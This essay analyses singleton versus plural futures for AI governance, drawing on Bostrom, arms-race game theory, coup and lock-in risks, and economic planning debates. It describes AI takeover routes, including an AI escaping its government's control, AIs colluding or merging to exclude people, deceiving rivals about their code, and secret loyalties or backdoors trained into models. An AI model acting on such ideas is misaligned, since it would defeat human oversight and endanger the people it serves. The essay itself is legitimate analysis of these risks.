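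### What a singleton could prevent

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve other coordination problems besides arms races, such as a future race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled such a race and predicted that the colonists would burn up resources that everyone could have shared.

A singleton formed early enough could also stop one state or small group from using a technological breakthrough to take most of the world's wealth. It could also redirect evolution, which otherwise favors whatever spreads, whether or not anyone values it. For example, AI workers that never rest or enjoy anything could outcompete all others and fill the world, even though nobody wanted that. A singleton could tax or ban them everywhere, whereas a country that banned them on its own would fall behind.

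Bostrom summarises the main objection as "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to somewhere better. About three million East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many of those who stayed watched West German television. The subjects of a bad world government would have nowhere to go and nothing to compare it with. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different kinds of society going within it, but a bad one would have no reason to.

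He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, mainly because people have organised themselves into ever larger units, from bands of hunters to nation states and international bodies. This forecast is not a reason to speed up the process.

### The vulnerable world

Bostrom made a stronger case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

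In his main example, one fact about physics is different, so anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Almost nobody wants to blow up a city, but if one person in a million did, that would be about 8,000 people today, and threats of punishment wouldn't deter them all.

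Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as world output falling by more than half for over ten years.

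Black balls could do their damage in several ways:

| What the technology does | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a few people cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs anyone can make | Policing that stops people before they act |
| Rewards powerful states for attacking | Weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | An authority that can restrain states |
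| Rewards many people for doing slight damage | A climate several times more sensitive to emissions | An authority that makes every state do its part |
| Causes a disaster nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever tries it first |

A singleton would help most with the middle two. It would do little to prevent an unforeseen accident, because even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead if they thought the experiment was safe.

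The policing needed to stop individuals could be extreme. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. At $140 a person each year, this would cost about 1% of the world's income. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a government could misuse it at any time. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it.

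Bostrom's claim is much narrower than the recommendation critics often attribute to him, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh their dangers. His argument supports an authority that can prevent the worst disasters, and he says this authority need not be able to make states cooperate on anything else. The argument therefore gives no reason to let a world authority run schools, set taxes or settle religious disputes.

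Narrower measures could deal with some black balls. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines. Such measures protect only against dangers that someone has thought of. But the general protection he describes would have definite and immediate drawbacks, while the size of the danger it guards against is unknown. It would also make a permanent tyranny, itself a kind of disaster, easier to bring about.

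### A race between two states

An arms race shows what kind of authority might be enough. Suppose two states each decide whether to race for a powerful military AI or hold back. State A gets the first number in each cell, and State B gets the second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. They both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

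Now suppose that someone reliably imposes a penalty of 2 on any state that races. Racing is then worth 2 if the other state holds back and −1 if it races too. Holding back is still worth 3 if the other state also holds back and 0 if it races, so each state does best by holding back whatever the other does. Both get 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

The enforcer doesn't have to be an AI, govern anything else, or even be a separate body. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so the members themselves penalized countries for staying out. The enforcer also doesn't have to catch every violation, as long as the penalty averages more than 1 across all violations. A penalty of 2 is enough if it catches more than half of them, and a penalty of 10 is enough if it catches more than a tenth.

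Violations involving AI may be hard to catch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of AI capabilities are often wrong. The paper notes, however, that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements. A large nuclear power could also refuse to pay, leaving the enforcer to choose between giving in and risking a war.

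States can sometimes refrain from racing without an enforcer if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose two states choose every year whether to race, and each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. The state that races first gains 1 point that year but loses 2 points in every later year, so racing is worthwhile only if it cares less than a third as much about each year as about the one before. The threat of retaliation would fail, however, if the first state to build a superintelligence gained permanent control, because the other state could no longer retaliate.

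The game also leaves out what Rendall and colleagues consider the new danger in this race, that people lose control of the AI. Suppose that whenever either state races, there is a 30% chance that an AI escapes and both states score −10 instead of their usual payoffs. A state that races alone now averages −0.2, so it does better to hold back as long as its rival does. If its rival races, it averages −2.3 by racing too and −3 by holding back. Each state now wants to do whatever the other does. Convincing evidence that the other side was holding back, which inspectors might be able to provide, would be enough without a penalty. If leaders believed the danger was this large, the case for a powerful world authority would be weaker, at least for this problem.

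### When more decision-makers add risk

Suppose 50 governments and companies each own an AI that could help to design a deadly germ, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. With 500 owners it would be over 99%.

One ruling AI with a 10% chance of a fatal flaw might look much safer. But three AIs that decide by majority could be safer still. If each has a 10% chance of such a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are flawed is

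3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. More decision-makers add risk when any one of them can cause the disaster alone, and they reduce it when several have to agree. Governments already treat nuclear weapons in both ways. Only nine states have them, and in American missile crews no officer can launch alone.

A majority vote helps only if the AIs have different flaws. Three copies of one model would share its flaw, so the risk would still be 10%. If half of each AI's risk came from a flaw common to all three, the vote would reduce the total risk only to about 5.8%. Real models seem to have a lot in common. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar errors even when different companies had built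 them, so better AIs may not be better at catching each other's mistakes.

Philosophers of science have a related reason to value variety. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) describe how most doctors came to believe that stomach acid caused ulcers, after an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved right in the 1980s. A more uniform profession might have dropped it. Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that varied teams of AIs should make deeper discoveries than one very capable system. But their argument is about science, where a hundred wrong guesses do little harm if one is right. If a hundred governments experimented with dangerous germs, a single mistake could do great harm.

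Three AIs that vote could still form a singleton together, so the calculation supports variety within one authority more than a world of rivals. The calculation also assumes that the AIs don't collude, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated with one another without permission.

The comparison between 39% and 10% also depends on invented numbers. If better safeguards reduced each owner's risk from 1% to about 0.2%, the 50 owners together would be no more dangerous than the ruler. The ruler would also have to be good at preventing catastrophes. If it prevented nine in ten, the combined chance of a flawed ruler or a catastrophe would rise from 10% to about 14%. People might recover from an epidemic, but a flawed ruler that nobody could remove would go on doing damage.

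### How one AI might come to rule

An AI might get too far ahead for anyone to stop it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines a decisive advantage as having an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. The usual explanation of how an AI would gain this advantage is that it improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and repeats the process until it is far ahead of its rivals.

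*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) explains how a country could also outgrow the others without attacking them. Suppose two economies grow in the same way, with one a year behind. If they double in size every year, the leader will always be twice as big. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, then after 21 months the leader has doubled three times and the other has not yet doubled once. No economy could keep this up for long, but a short period might be enough for the leader to outgrow the rest.

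Takahashi gives reasons to doubt that a small lead would be enough. The computing power needed to solve many problems rises very steeply with their size. For example, if looking one step further ahead in a contest takes twice the computing power, an AI with a thousand times its rival's computing power can look only about ten steps further. To improve its hardware, an AI also has to test new materials, and physical processes limit how fast those experiments can run. Even so, Takahashi thinks an AI that gained a lead by luck might make it permanent before the others caught up.

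History suggests that an early lead can disappear quickly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but it didn't take over the world, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Bostrom notes that Soviet spies sped this up by only a year or two. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. They also warn that a country might attack in a crisis because it wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

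If one side did win, it would rule the world because it had developed AI fastest, and the fastest developer is not necessarily the wisest or the most careful. The winner could be a government that ruled through the leading AI. The AI itself would become the ruler only if it escaped the government's control.

Several AIs might also merge. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over some resources, but fighting would destroy a third of the resources. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining two thirds, so fighting would get each AI one third of the total on average. Both would do better to build a joint successor that devotes half of the resources to each side's goals. People could make similar bargains, but Fearon argued in 1995 that they often don't, because each side hides its strength and can't trust the other to keep its promises. AIs might overcome these problems by inspecting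 each other's code.

Such a merger would be harder than it sounds. A modern AI's goals come from training rather than line-by-line instructions, and they are spread over billions of numbers that nobody can yet read reliably. An AI might also show its rival one version of itself and run another. But if mergers did become easy, the AIs that people had counted on to check one another could make a deal that left people out.

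States might create a single authority by treaty. Bostrom thinks support for one could grow gradually, or quickly after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars, but neither became a world government. Nuclear weapons didn't lead to one either. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. Both sides knew the danger, but by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads.

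Bostrom draws a pessimistic lesson from this. Governments take years to negotiate, any of them can hold out for better terms, and one that agreed earlier may change its mind while the others are still talking. A new danger might leave them only months. But reluctant states can insist on vetoes, time limits and a right to leave before they consent. Those conditions make a treaty the route least likely to produce a ruler that nobody can remove, though they may also keep it from ever producing a singleton.

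### Lock-in

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, the army changed sides, the economy failed or another country invaded. An AI ruler wouldn't grow old. It could use machines as soldiers and police, and it could detect opposition before anyone had time to organise. If it ruled the whole world, no other country would be left to invade it.

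A stable order could also protect freedom. A world authority might guarantee elections, free speech and the right to move, and stop any later majority or general from abolishing them. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy an earlier republic partly by legal means. Someone who thinks democracies are fragile could reasonably want such a guarantee for everyone, backed by an enforcer that can't be bribed or frightened.

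But the people who write permanent rules have the blind spots of their time. Until 1808, the United States Constitution also barred any amendment to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. If an incorruptible machine had enforced that clause forever, its reliability would have made things worse, because Congress could never have banned those imports.

One answer is to make only the means of correction permanent, such as free elections and the right to criticise the ruler. This is much better than fixing a detailed list of values, but it doesn't remove the problem. Someone still has to decide who may vote and whether future digital minds count, and an AI enforcing the rules would have to interpret them in cases their authors never imagined. People could correct a bad interpretation only if they could still overrule the AI, and then they would have delegated enforcement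 without handing over power permanently.

### Capture by the people who control the system

People would also have a reason to steal a system that can control the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an optimistic outcome in which the country that wins the race promises not to interfere with other countries and shares the benefits of superintelligence, and those countries agree not to build their own. But the winner might then face a "snap coup". An engineer or foreign hacker could hide a backdoor in the AI, use it to take control, and overpower the army and the government.

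Coups have usually needed many people's help. In August 1991, hard-liners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. They failed within three days, partly because soldiers wouldn't attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. With machines that obeyed every order, the plotters could have carried out the attack.

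*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group could seize power with AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A company's staff could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models it helped build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover while everyone else had weaker ones.

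These dangers can arise even without a world ruler. A president could use AI to end democracy in one country, but other countries could shelter his opponents and keep their own AIs out of his reach. With a single world system, one successful coup would be enough to take control everywhere. Dividing control among several groups would make a coup harder, though it wouldn't help much if they all relied on software from the same compromised supplier.

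A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that people who try to seize power this way would have to trust the AI with a great deal and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. A badly aligned AI might then keep the power for itself. So it would be a mistake to accept a human dictatorship for the sake of safety from AI, because trying to create one could also make an AI takeover more likely.

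### Naam's two futures

The writer Ramez Naam contrasts two futures that people hope would be safe, which he calls "Singleton" and "Plural". In the first, the most trustworthy people also happen to build the first superintelligence, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the second, billions of people have access to many AIs, and safety comes from their ability to check and defend against one another. He expects the plural future to include accidents and crimes, but he prefers it because concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks anyone who wants a singleton has to provide very strong evidence, and that so far they have mostly offered thought experiments.

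Naam is right that the singleton future depends on a lot of assumptions. The most careful developers would have to be the fastest, get the design right, and keep control of the AI afterwards. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all three would be only 12.5%.

His historical evidence is less conclusive. The free societies he admires spread many kinds of power widely, but they don't let citizens own nuclear weapons. One of Naam's readers made this objection by asking him to picture a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The history of printing presses and mobile phones is weak evidence about a technology that could let one person kill millions. Giving people more AI makes everyone safer only if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. It might do that with software, where a company can repair a fault on every computer in a day,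 but this is less likely with germs, because vaccines take months to make and distribute.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that a lasting singleton is impossible. Minds and states hold together mainly while struggling against something outside them. A ruler of the world would have no outside enemy, so its parts would start to compete for power. To stay united, an AI would at least have to keep its data centres in the eastern and western United States from going to war with each other. The ruler's values would also change, because any set of values relies on a picture of the world, and a successful ruler would change the world until that picture no longer fitted. Palladium points out that Americans still value liberty but no longer agree on what it means.

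The essay also relies on results in mathematical logic, such as Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its goals and didn't find one. But the lack of a proof doesn't show that a system will fail. Banks rely on computers that nobody has proved consistent. Copies of a program can also compare themselves with the original and repair any difference, which human officials can't do.

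Palladium's argument is most convincing against the claim that a singleton would last forever. A world order with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. But a tyranny that lasted two centuries would still be terrible for the people living under it. The essay also predicts that, without a singleton, there would be a world of competing superintelligences that may be "incompatible with natural humanity", so people might not do well in that case either.

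### Whether many AIs would protect people

Supporters of having many AIs often expect them to restrain one another. Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that if one AI tried to exterminate people, others might stop it because they expected its success to make it stronger than them. People under a single hostile AI would not have this protection.

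This could work, but it would make people's survival depend on the rivals' interests. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland, which disappeared from the map for more than a century. Rival AIs might similarly agree to share out land or energy that people needed. People would be safer if they still controlled something the AIs couldn't do without, such as power stations or chip factories, or if some of the AIs cared about them.

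A plural order might not last either. Even if many superintelligences hold power, Takahashi doesn't rule out one of them later gaining a decisive advantage. A government could keep its AI under strict human control and then lose ground to one that didn't, just as the delivery firm with reviewers lost customers to the firm without them. If the AIs became evenly matched, small improvements could upset the balance, so each would have a reason to attack before its rival pulled ahead. For centuries, Europe's balance of power stopped any one country from ruling the continent, but it also produced repeated wars and collapsed in 1914.

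Those dangers make some common restraint necessary, but not necessarily a single ruler. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI power is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account and contest their decisions. A body that could only inspect large computing centres and punish states for building forbidden weapons would deal with much of the race and leave most other decisions with whoever makes them now. It would still need enough force to restrain a superpower, and people would have to make sure it didn't use that force for anything else.

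## Whether one planner could know enough to run the world

A body that only inspected large computing centres would need to know where the chips were and what they were used for. An AI that coordinated everything would also need to know enough to decide how much steel to make, which towns should get a new clinic, and whether a dry region's water should go to its farms or its cities. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether any central authority could make such decisions well. They had socialist governments in mind, but most of their arguments apply to any planner.

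### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises considered a society in which the community owns all the factories, land and raw materials. People there could still trade consumer goods. If they swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials would learn how much people valued each. But nobody would buy or sell a blast furnace, so it would have no price.

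Mises used the example of a new railway to show why planners need prices. The line would make some transport cheaper, but building it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. In a market economy, the builders can add up these costs in money and compare the total with the savings. Without prices, they have only a list of quantities, and no way to tell whether the iron would do more good in ploughs. Counting hours of labour doesn't solve this, because two goods may each take ten hours to make, including the time spent on their materials, while one uses twice as much of a scarce ore. Mises thought a planned economy could manage without such calculations only if nothing ever changed.

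The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. It could start with any prices, then raise them for goods in shortage and lower them for goods in surplus. Managers of state firms would treat these prices as real and choose the cheapest way to produce. If prices settled, they would match those of a competitive market.

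In 1967 Lange wrote that computers had made his reply much simpler, because a planner could now put all the equations into a machine and have the answer "in less than a second". He thought the market was a slow, pre-electronic computing device, prone to booms and slumps. But he admitted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, in which case planners would have to keep using the market.

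In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) thought the main obstacle to planning was that nobody ever has all the relevant facts, rather than that the equations are hard to solve. If someone did have them all, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. But a shipper knows which boats are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat will be free next week. Much of this knowledge is useful only briefly, and only if the person who has it can act on it.

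Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have themselves. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer, and they don't need to know in order to use less of it.

For decades, most economists thought Lange had won. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes how a later group of historians decided that the two sides had been addressing different problems. Lange showed how to find the right prices when tastes and technology stay the same, whereas Mises and Hayek wanted to know how an economy adapts to changes in them. Hayek's essay supports this reading, because he says economic problems arise only from change.

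A planner faces four separate problems. It has to compute a plan, collect the data for it, get truthful reports from people who might gain by lying, and choose a goal. Lange's computer deals only with the first.

### Computing the plan

Suppose that making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal wears out a tenth of a tonne of steel. Households and builders want 140 tonnes of coal and 100 tonnes of steel. The mines have to produce more than 140 tonnes because the steelworks need coal too, and the steelworks have to supply the mines. The planner has to solve

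x = Ax + d

where d lists what the final users want, A records how much of each product goes into making every other, and x lists the total amounts to produce. Here the answer is 200 tonnes of coal and 120 tonnes of steel.

A real economy has far more products. Cottrell and Cockshott, an economist and a computer scientist who favour socialist planning, used an estimate of 10 million for the Soviet Union. They calculated that a fast computer of the mid-1980s would take about 1.5 million years to solve the equations by the standard method. Starting with a rough answer and improving it twenty times would cut this to about three years. Most products have few direct inputs, perhaps a hundred each, so nearly all the entries in A are zero. A program that also skips the zeros would finish in about 17 minutes.

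This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the arithmetic is impossible, but it assumes that the recipe for each product is fixed. A planner also has to choose among recipes, such as steel or concrete for a bridge, and decide when to replace old machines. These choices make the calculation much harder, and finding the best plan for a whole economy may remain impossible. But the planner only has to do better than the existing system, and computing is the problem that more intelligence is most likely to solve.

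A recent simulation seems to show a planner easily outperforming markets. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) tests a computer planner against two simulated markets in imaginary economies with 150 industries, and scores each on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution. In the test economies, the planner's average loss was 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one.

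Fernández Salguero himself warns against taking this as evidence that planning works better. Only the planner could see which industries supplied which. In one typical economy, about 41% of industries had no firms, so the market couldn't make their products. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The simulation shows how someone might compare the two systems, but so far it mostly gives the planner the facts that Hayek said a planner wouldn't have.

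### Collecting what people know

Hayek argued that a central authority would have to rely on statistics, which lump together things that differ in quality or location. A ministry might know that a region has 4,000 tonnes of apples without knowing that half of them will rot by Friday. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) thinks AI may have changed the terms of this argument. But in his article, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work*, he infers that on Hayek's view even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle such knowledge.

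That seems too strong, because an AI doesn't have to work from statistics. It could read every delivery note, watch every warehouse through a camera, and track each crate of apples separately. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out that Walmart's headquarters already uses detailed sales data to learn what only a local shopkeeper would once have known. AI can also study recordings of experienced workers to learn skills that people have trouble explaining.

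Their model shows how this could move control to the centre. It has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. A manager has to learn what people in her neighbourhood like to eat. She works harder at this if she owns the café, because she could still profit from what she learned if she fell out with headquarters. As long as nobody can take over her knowledge, the business does better if she is the owner.

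Once AI can turn her knowledge into data that headquarters can own, coordination matters more. Central ownership is then sure to be better in the model if

λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of that value she could get on her own. If she could get half of it alone, coordination would have to multiply it by more than 2.5. If she could get none, any gain from coordination would be enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to lead to larger firms and less freedom for local managers. They also warn that centralisation may give people less reason to acquire skills. If the manager stops learning about her neighbourhood, the AI will eventually have nothing new to copy from her.

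Some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. A commuter may not know what ten minutes of her time is worth until she sees the fare for the faster train. An AI could often predict her choice correctly from the choices of similar people. But someone still has to offer people new things to accept or refuse. In 1975, nobody could have learned from records how much people would pay for a mobile phone. A planner could run such experiments itself, but it would have to let many fail and let people try their unpopular ideas.

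Conditions also change while the planner is collecting data. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which restates Hayek's argument, lists the speed of change among the reasons central authorities can't use local knowledge effectively. Faster machines help the planner keep up, but they also make conditions change faster. If companies and households use AI to make their own plans, a central AI has to predict the behaviour of many systems that may be nearly as capable as it is.

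Large companies show that central planning can work on a big scale. Walmart's revenue is larger than the output of many countries, and its departments don't bid against each other for shelf space. But Mises, answering an earlier version of this argument, pointed out that a company can judge its departments because it knows the outside prices of their supplies and products. Even the Soviet bloc based the prices of trade among its members on world market prices. A single world planner that owned everything could calculate its own prices, as Lange proposed, but it would have no outside prices to check them against.

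### Getting truthful reports

A decision can be computed centrally even if no one at the center starts out with the knowledge it requires. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) gives elections and auctions as examples, in which an official collects information from many people and applies a fixed procedure to it. Many power grids work like this. Plant owners tell the operator how much electricity they can supply and at what cost, and a computer decides which plants should run.

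Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW) for the next hour. Plant A can supply up to 60 MW at $20 for each megawatt, and plant B can supply up to 80 MW at $50. If a and b are the amounts they produce, the computer has to

minimise 20a + 50b, where a + b = 100, a is at most 60 and b is at most 80.

The cheapest plan is to run A at full power and get the other 40 MW from B, which costs 60 × $20 + 40 × $50 = $3,200. One more megawatt would have to come from B, so the price is $50, and both plants receive it. This is the kind of price Lange had in mind, and a computer can find it for thousands of plants within minutes.

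Now suppose one company owns both plants. If it reports its costs truthfully, it receives $5,000, spends $3,200 and makes a profit of $1,800. If it claims that B costs $70, the computer chooses the same plan, because the city still needs B. But the price rises to $70, so the company receives $7,000 and makes a profit of $3,800. The computer has calculated correctly, and a more powerful one would give the same answer.

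The lie works this well only because no cheaper supply exists. If a rival could provide plenty of power at $55, the company couldn't push the price above that, and it could gain at most about $500 by lying. Competition therefore limits how much a company can gain from a false report. A planner that merged all the plants into one organisation would lose this protection. However, the managers might then have less reason to lie about profits and more reason to lie about how hard their jobs were.

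A clever AI could also check the claim by working out B's cost from fuel prices and engineering records, as the market monitors of American power grids already try to do. This would catch many lies, but some costs are hard to observe, such as the risk that an old turbine will break if it runs all night. Owners would also have AI to help them write believable claims.

Another approach is to pay people so that honesty is their best policy. Suppose the two plants have different owners, and a backup supplier can provide any amount at $80. Without A, the city's power would cost $5,600. With A running, everyone else's power costs $2,000. The operator pays A the difference, $3,600, and pays B $3,200 by the same reasoning. A plant's own claim can change how much it runs, but not the rate it gets for running that amount, so neither owner can gain by lying on its own. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves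 mechanism.

However, getting honest answers costs the city extra. It now pays $6,800, but would have paid $5,000 if both owners had told the truth without an incentive. The owners can also conspire. If B claims a cost of $79, its own payment doesn't change but A's rises to $4,760, and A could secretly share the extra money. A more intelligent planner might design better rules and catch more conspiracies, but it would still have to pay people for what only they know, or find another way to learn it.

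### Soviet planning and Chile's Cybersyn

The Soviet Union ran the longest trial of central planning. From 1928, a state committee called Gosplan prepared five-year plans for the economy and yearly plans that set production targets for ministries and factories. For each important material, officials compared the expected supply with total requests, then adjusted the targets until the two roughly matched.

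Soviet central planning moved workers and materials into heavy industry very fast. It helped the country arm itself against Germany and launch the first satellite in 1957. It was also brutal, and millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933 after the state forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain.

Soviet planners never had a detailed picture of the economy. Their first input–output model, built in 1960, covered only 157 products, according to Cottrell and Cockshott. In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network of computing centres for planning. The leadership refused to fund the full project in 1970, partly because ministries were fighting over who would control it. Yuri Maltsev, a former Moscow economist, attacks Soviet planning fiercely in his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay. He recalls a colleague's joke that a fully balanced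 plan for the next year would be ready in 30,000 years, and says the government set 22 million prices and more than 90 million work quotas.

A faster computer wouldn't have made managers report honestly. When a factory beat its target, officials often raised the next year's target, so managers hid what their factories could do and hoarded materials. Maltsev adds that the state set each firm's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so a firm could earn more by spending more. Targets could also be poor measures of what people needed. A factory with a target in tonnes, for example, had a reason to make its products heavy.

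Soviet growth slowed from the 1970s, and low oil prices in the 1980s cut the country's export earnings. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms then weakened the planners before working markets could replace them. Maltsev writes that by then, official figures showed 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from state shops. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Its record is strong evidence against planning by officials who have slow computers and can punish their critics, but weaker evidence about a planner with excellent data and a free press, which no country has tried.

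Chile tried a quite different approach in 1971, when Salvador Allende's socialist government invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help run the industries it was taking over. In his system, Project Cybersyn, factories sent daily figures to Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. A program looked for unusual changes, such as a sudden fall in output or a rise in absences, and warned the factory first. Higher officials heard about the problem only if the factory didn't fix it within a set time.

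When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to find out which trucks were still running and which places were short of supplies. But the project's famous control room never went into regular use. The army overthrew Allende in September 1973 and abandoned the project.

Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* connects Cybersyn with Lange's dream of a computer that could replace the market, but Cybersyn was much more limited and didn't calculate prices or a national plan. Fernández Salguero, drawing on the historian Eden Medina's account, values it as an attempt to combine central reporting with local decisions. Nobody can say whether it would have worked. It lasted about two years, while Chile had severe shortages and very high inflation, and a coup ended it before anyone could compare its results with those of ordinary management.

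### Deciding what people want

A planner with perfect data would still need a goal. Telling it to do what people want may not give it one, because a group may not want any one thing in the way a person does. Suppose three voters have to choose between a hospital, a school and a tax cut.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Hospital | School | Tax cut |
| **Ben** | School | Tax cut | Hospital |
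| **Carla** | Tax cut | Hospital | School |

Ann and Carla prefer the hospital to the school, Ann and Ben prefer the school to the tax cut, and Ben and Carla prefer the tax cut to the hospital. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whichever option the planner picks, two of the three voters agree on another they would prefer.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the hospital faces the school first and the winner faces the tax cut, the tax cut wins. If the school faces the tax cut first, the hospital wins. An AI that set the order could get any of the three results while counting every ballot correctly.

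In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, who may rank the options in any order. Arrow's theorem says that no method of combining their rankings into a consistent ranking for the group can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
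- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the group's.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem in the 1970s about voting rules that use people's rankings to pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, then somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting her preferences, unless one voter always gets her way.

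Ann can do this when the first vote is between the hospital and the school. If she votes honestly, the hospital wins that round but then loses to the tax cut, which she likes least. If she votes for the school instead, it wins the first round and then beats the tax cut, so she gets her second choice.

These theorems apply to parliaments as much as to machines, and people have governed themselves in spite of them. The theorems also have exceptions. If voters are choosing a tax rate, and each prefers rates closer to her own favourite, the middle voter's favourite beats every other rate and nobody gains by lying. Discussion can sometimes bring people's views closer to this pattern, and AI mediators might help.

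A planner could also ask people how strongly they feel. If Ann's child urgently needs a hospital and the others hardly care, the hospital looks like the right choice. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only rankings, but asking about strength of feeling gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. An AI might avoid that problem if it could read people's real feelings from their behaviour, or learn them from each person's own AI representative. It would still have to decide how Ann's distress compares with Ben's annoyance, and whether a person who feels everything intensely should get more than someone who doesn't.

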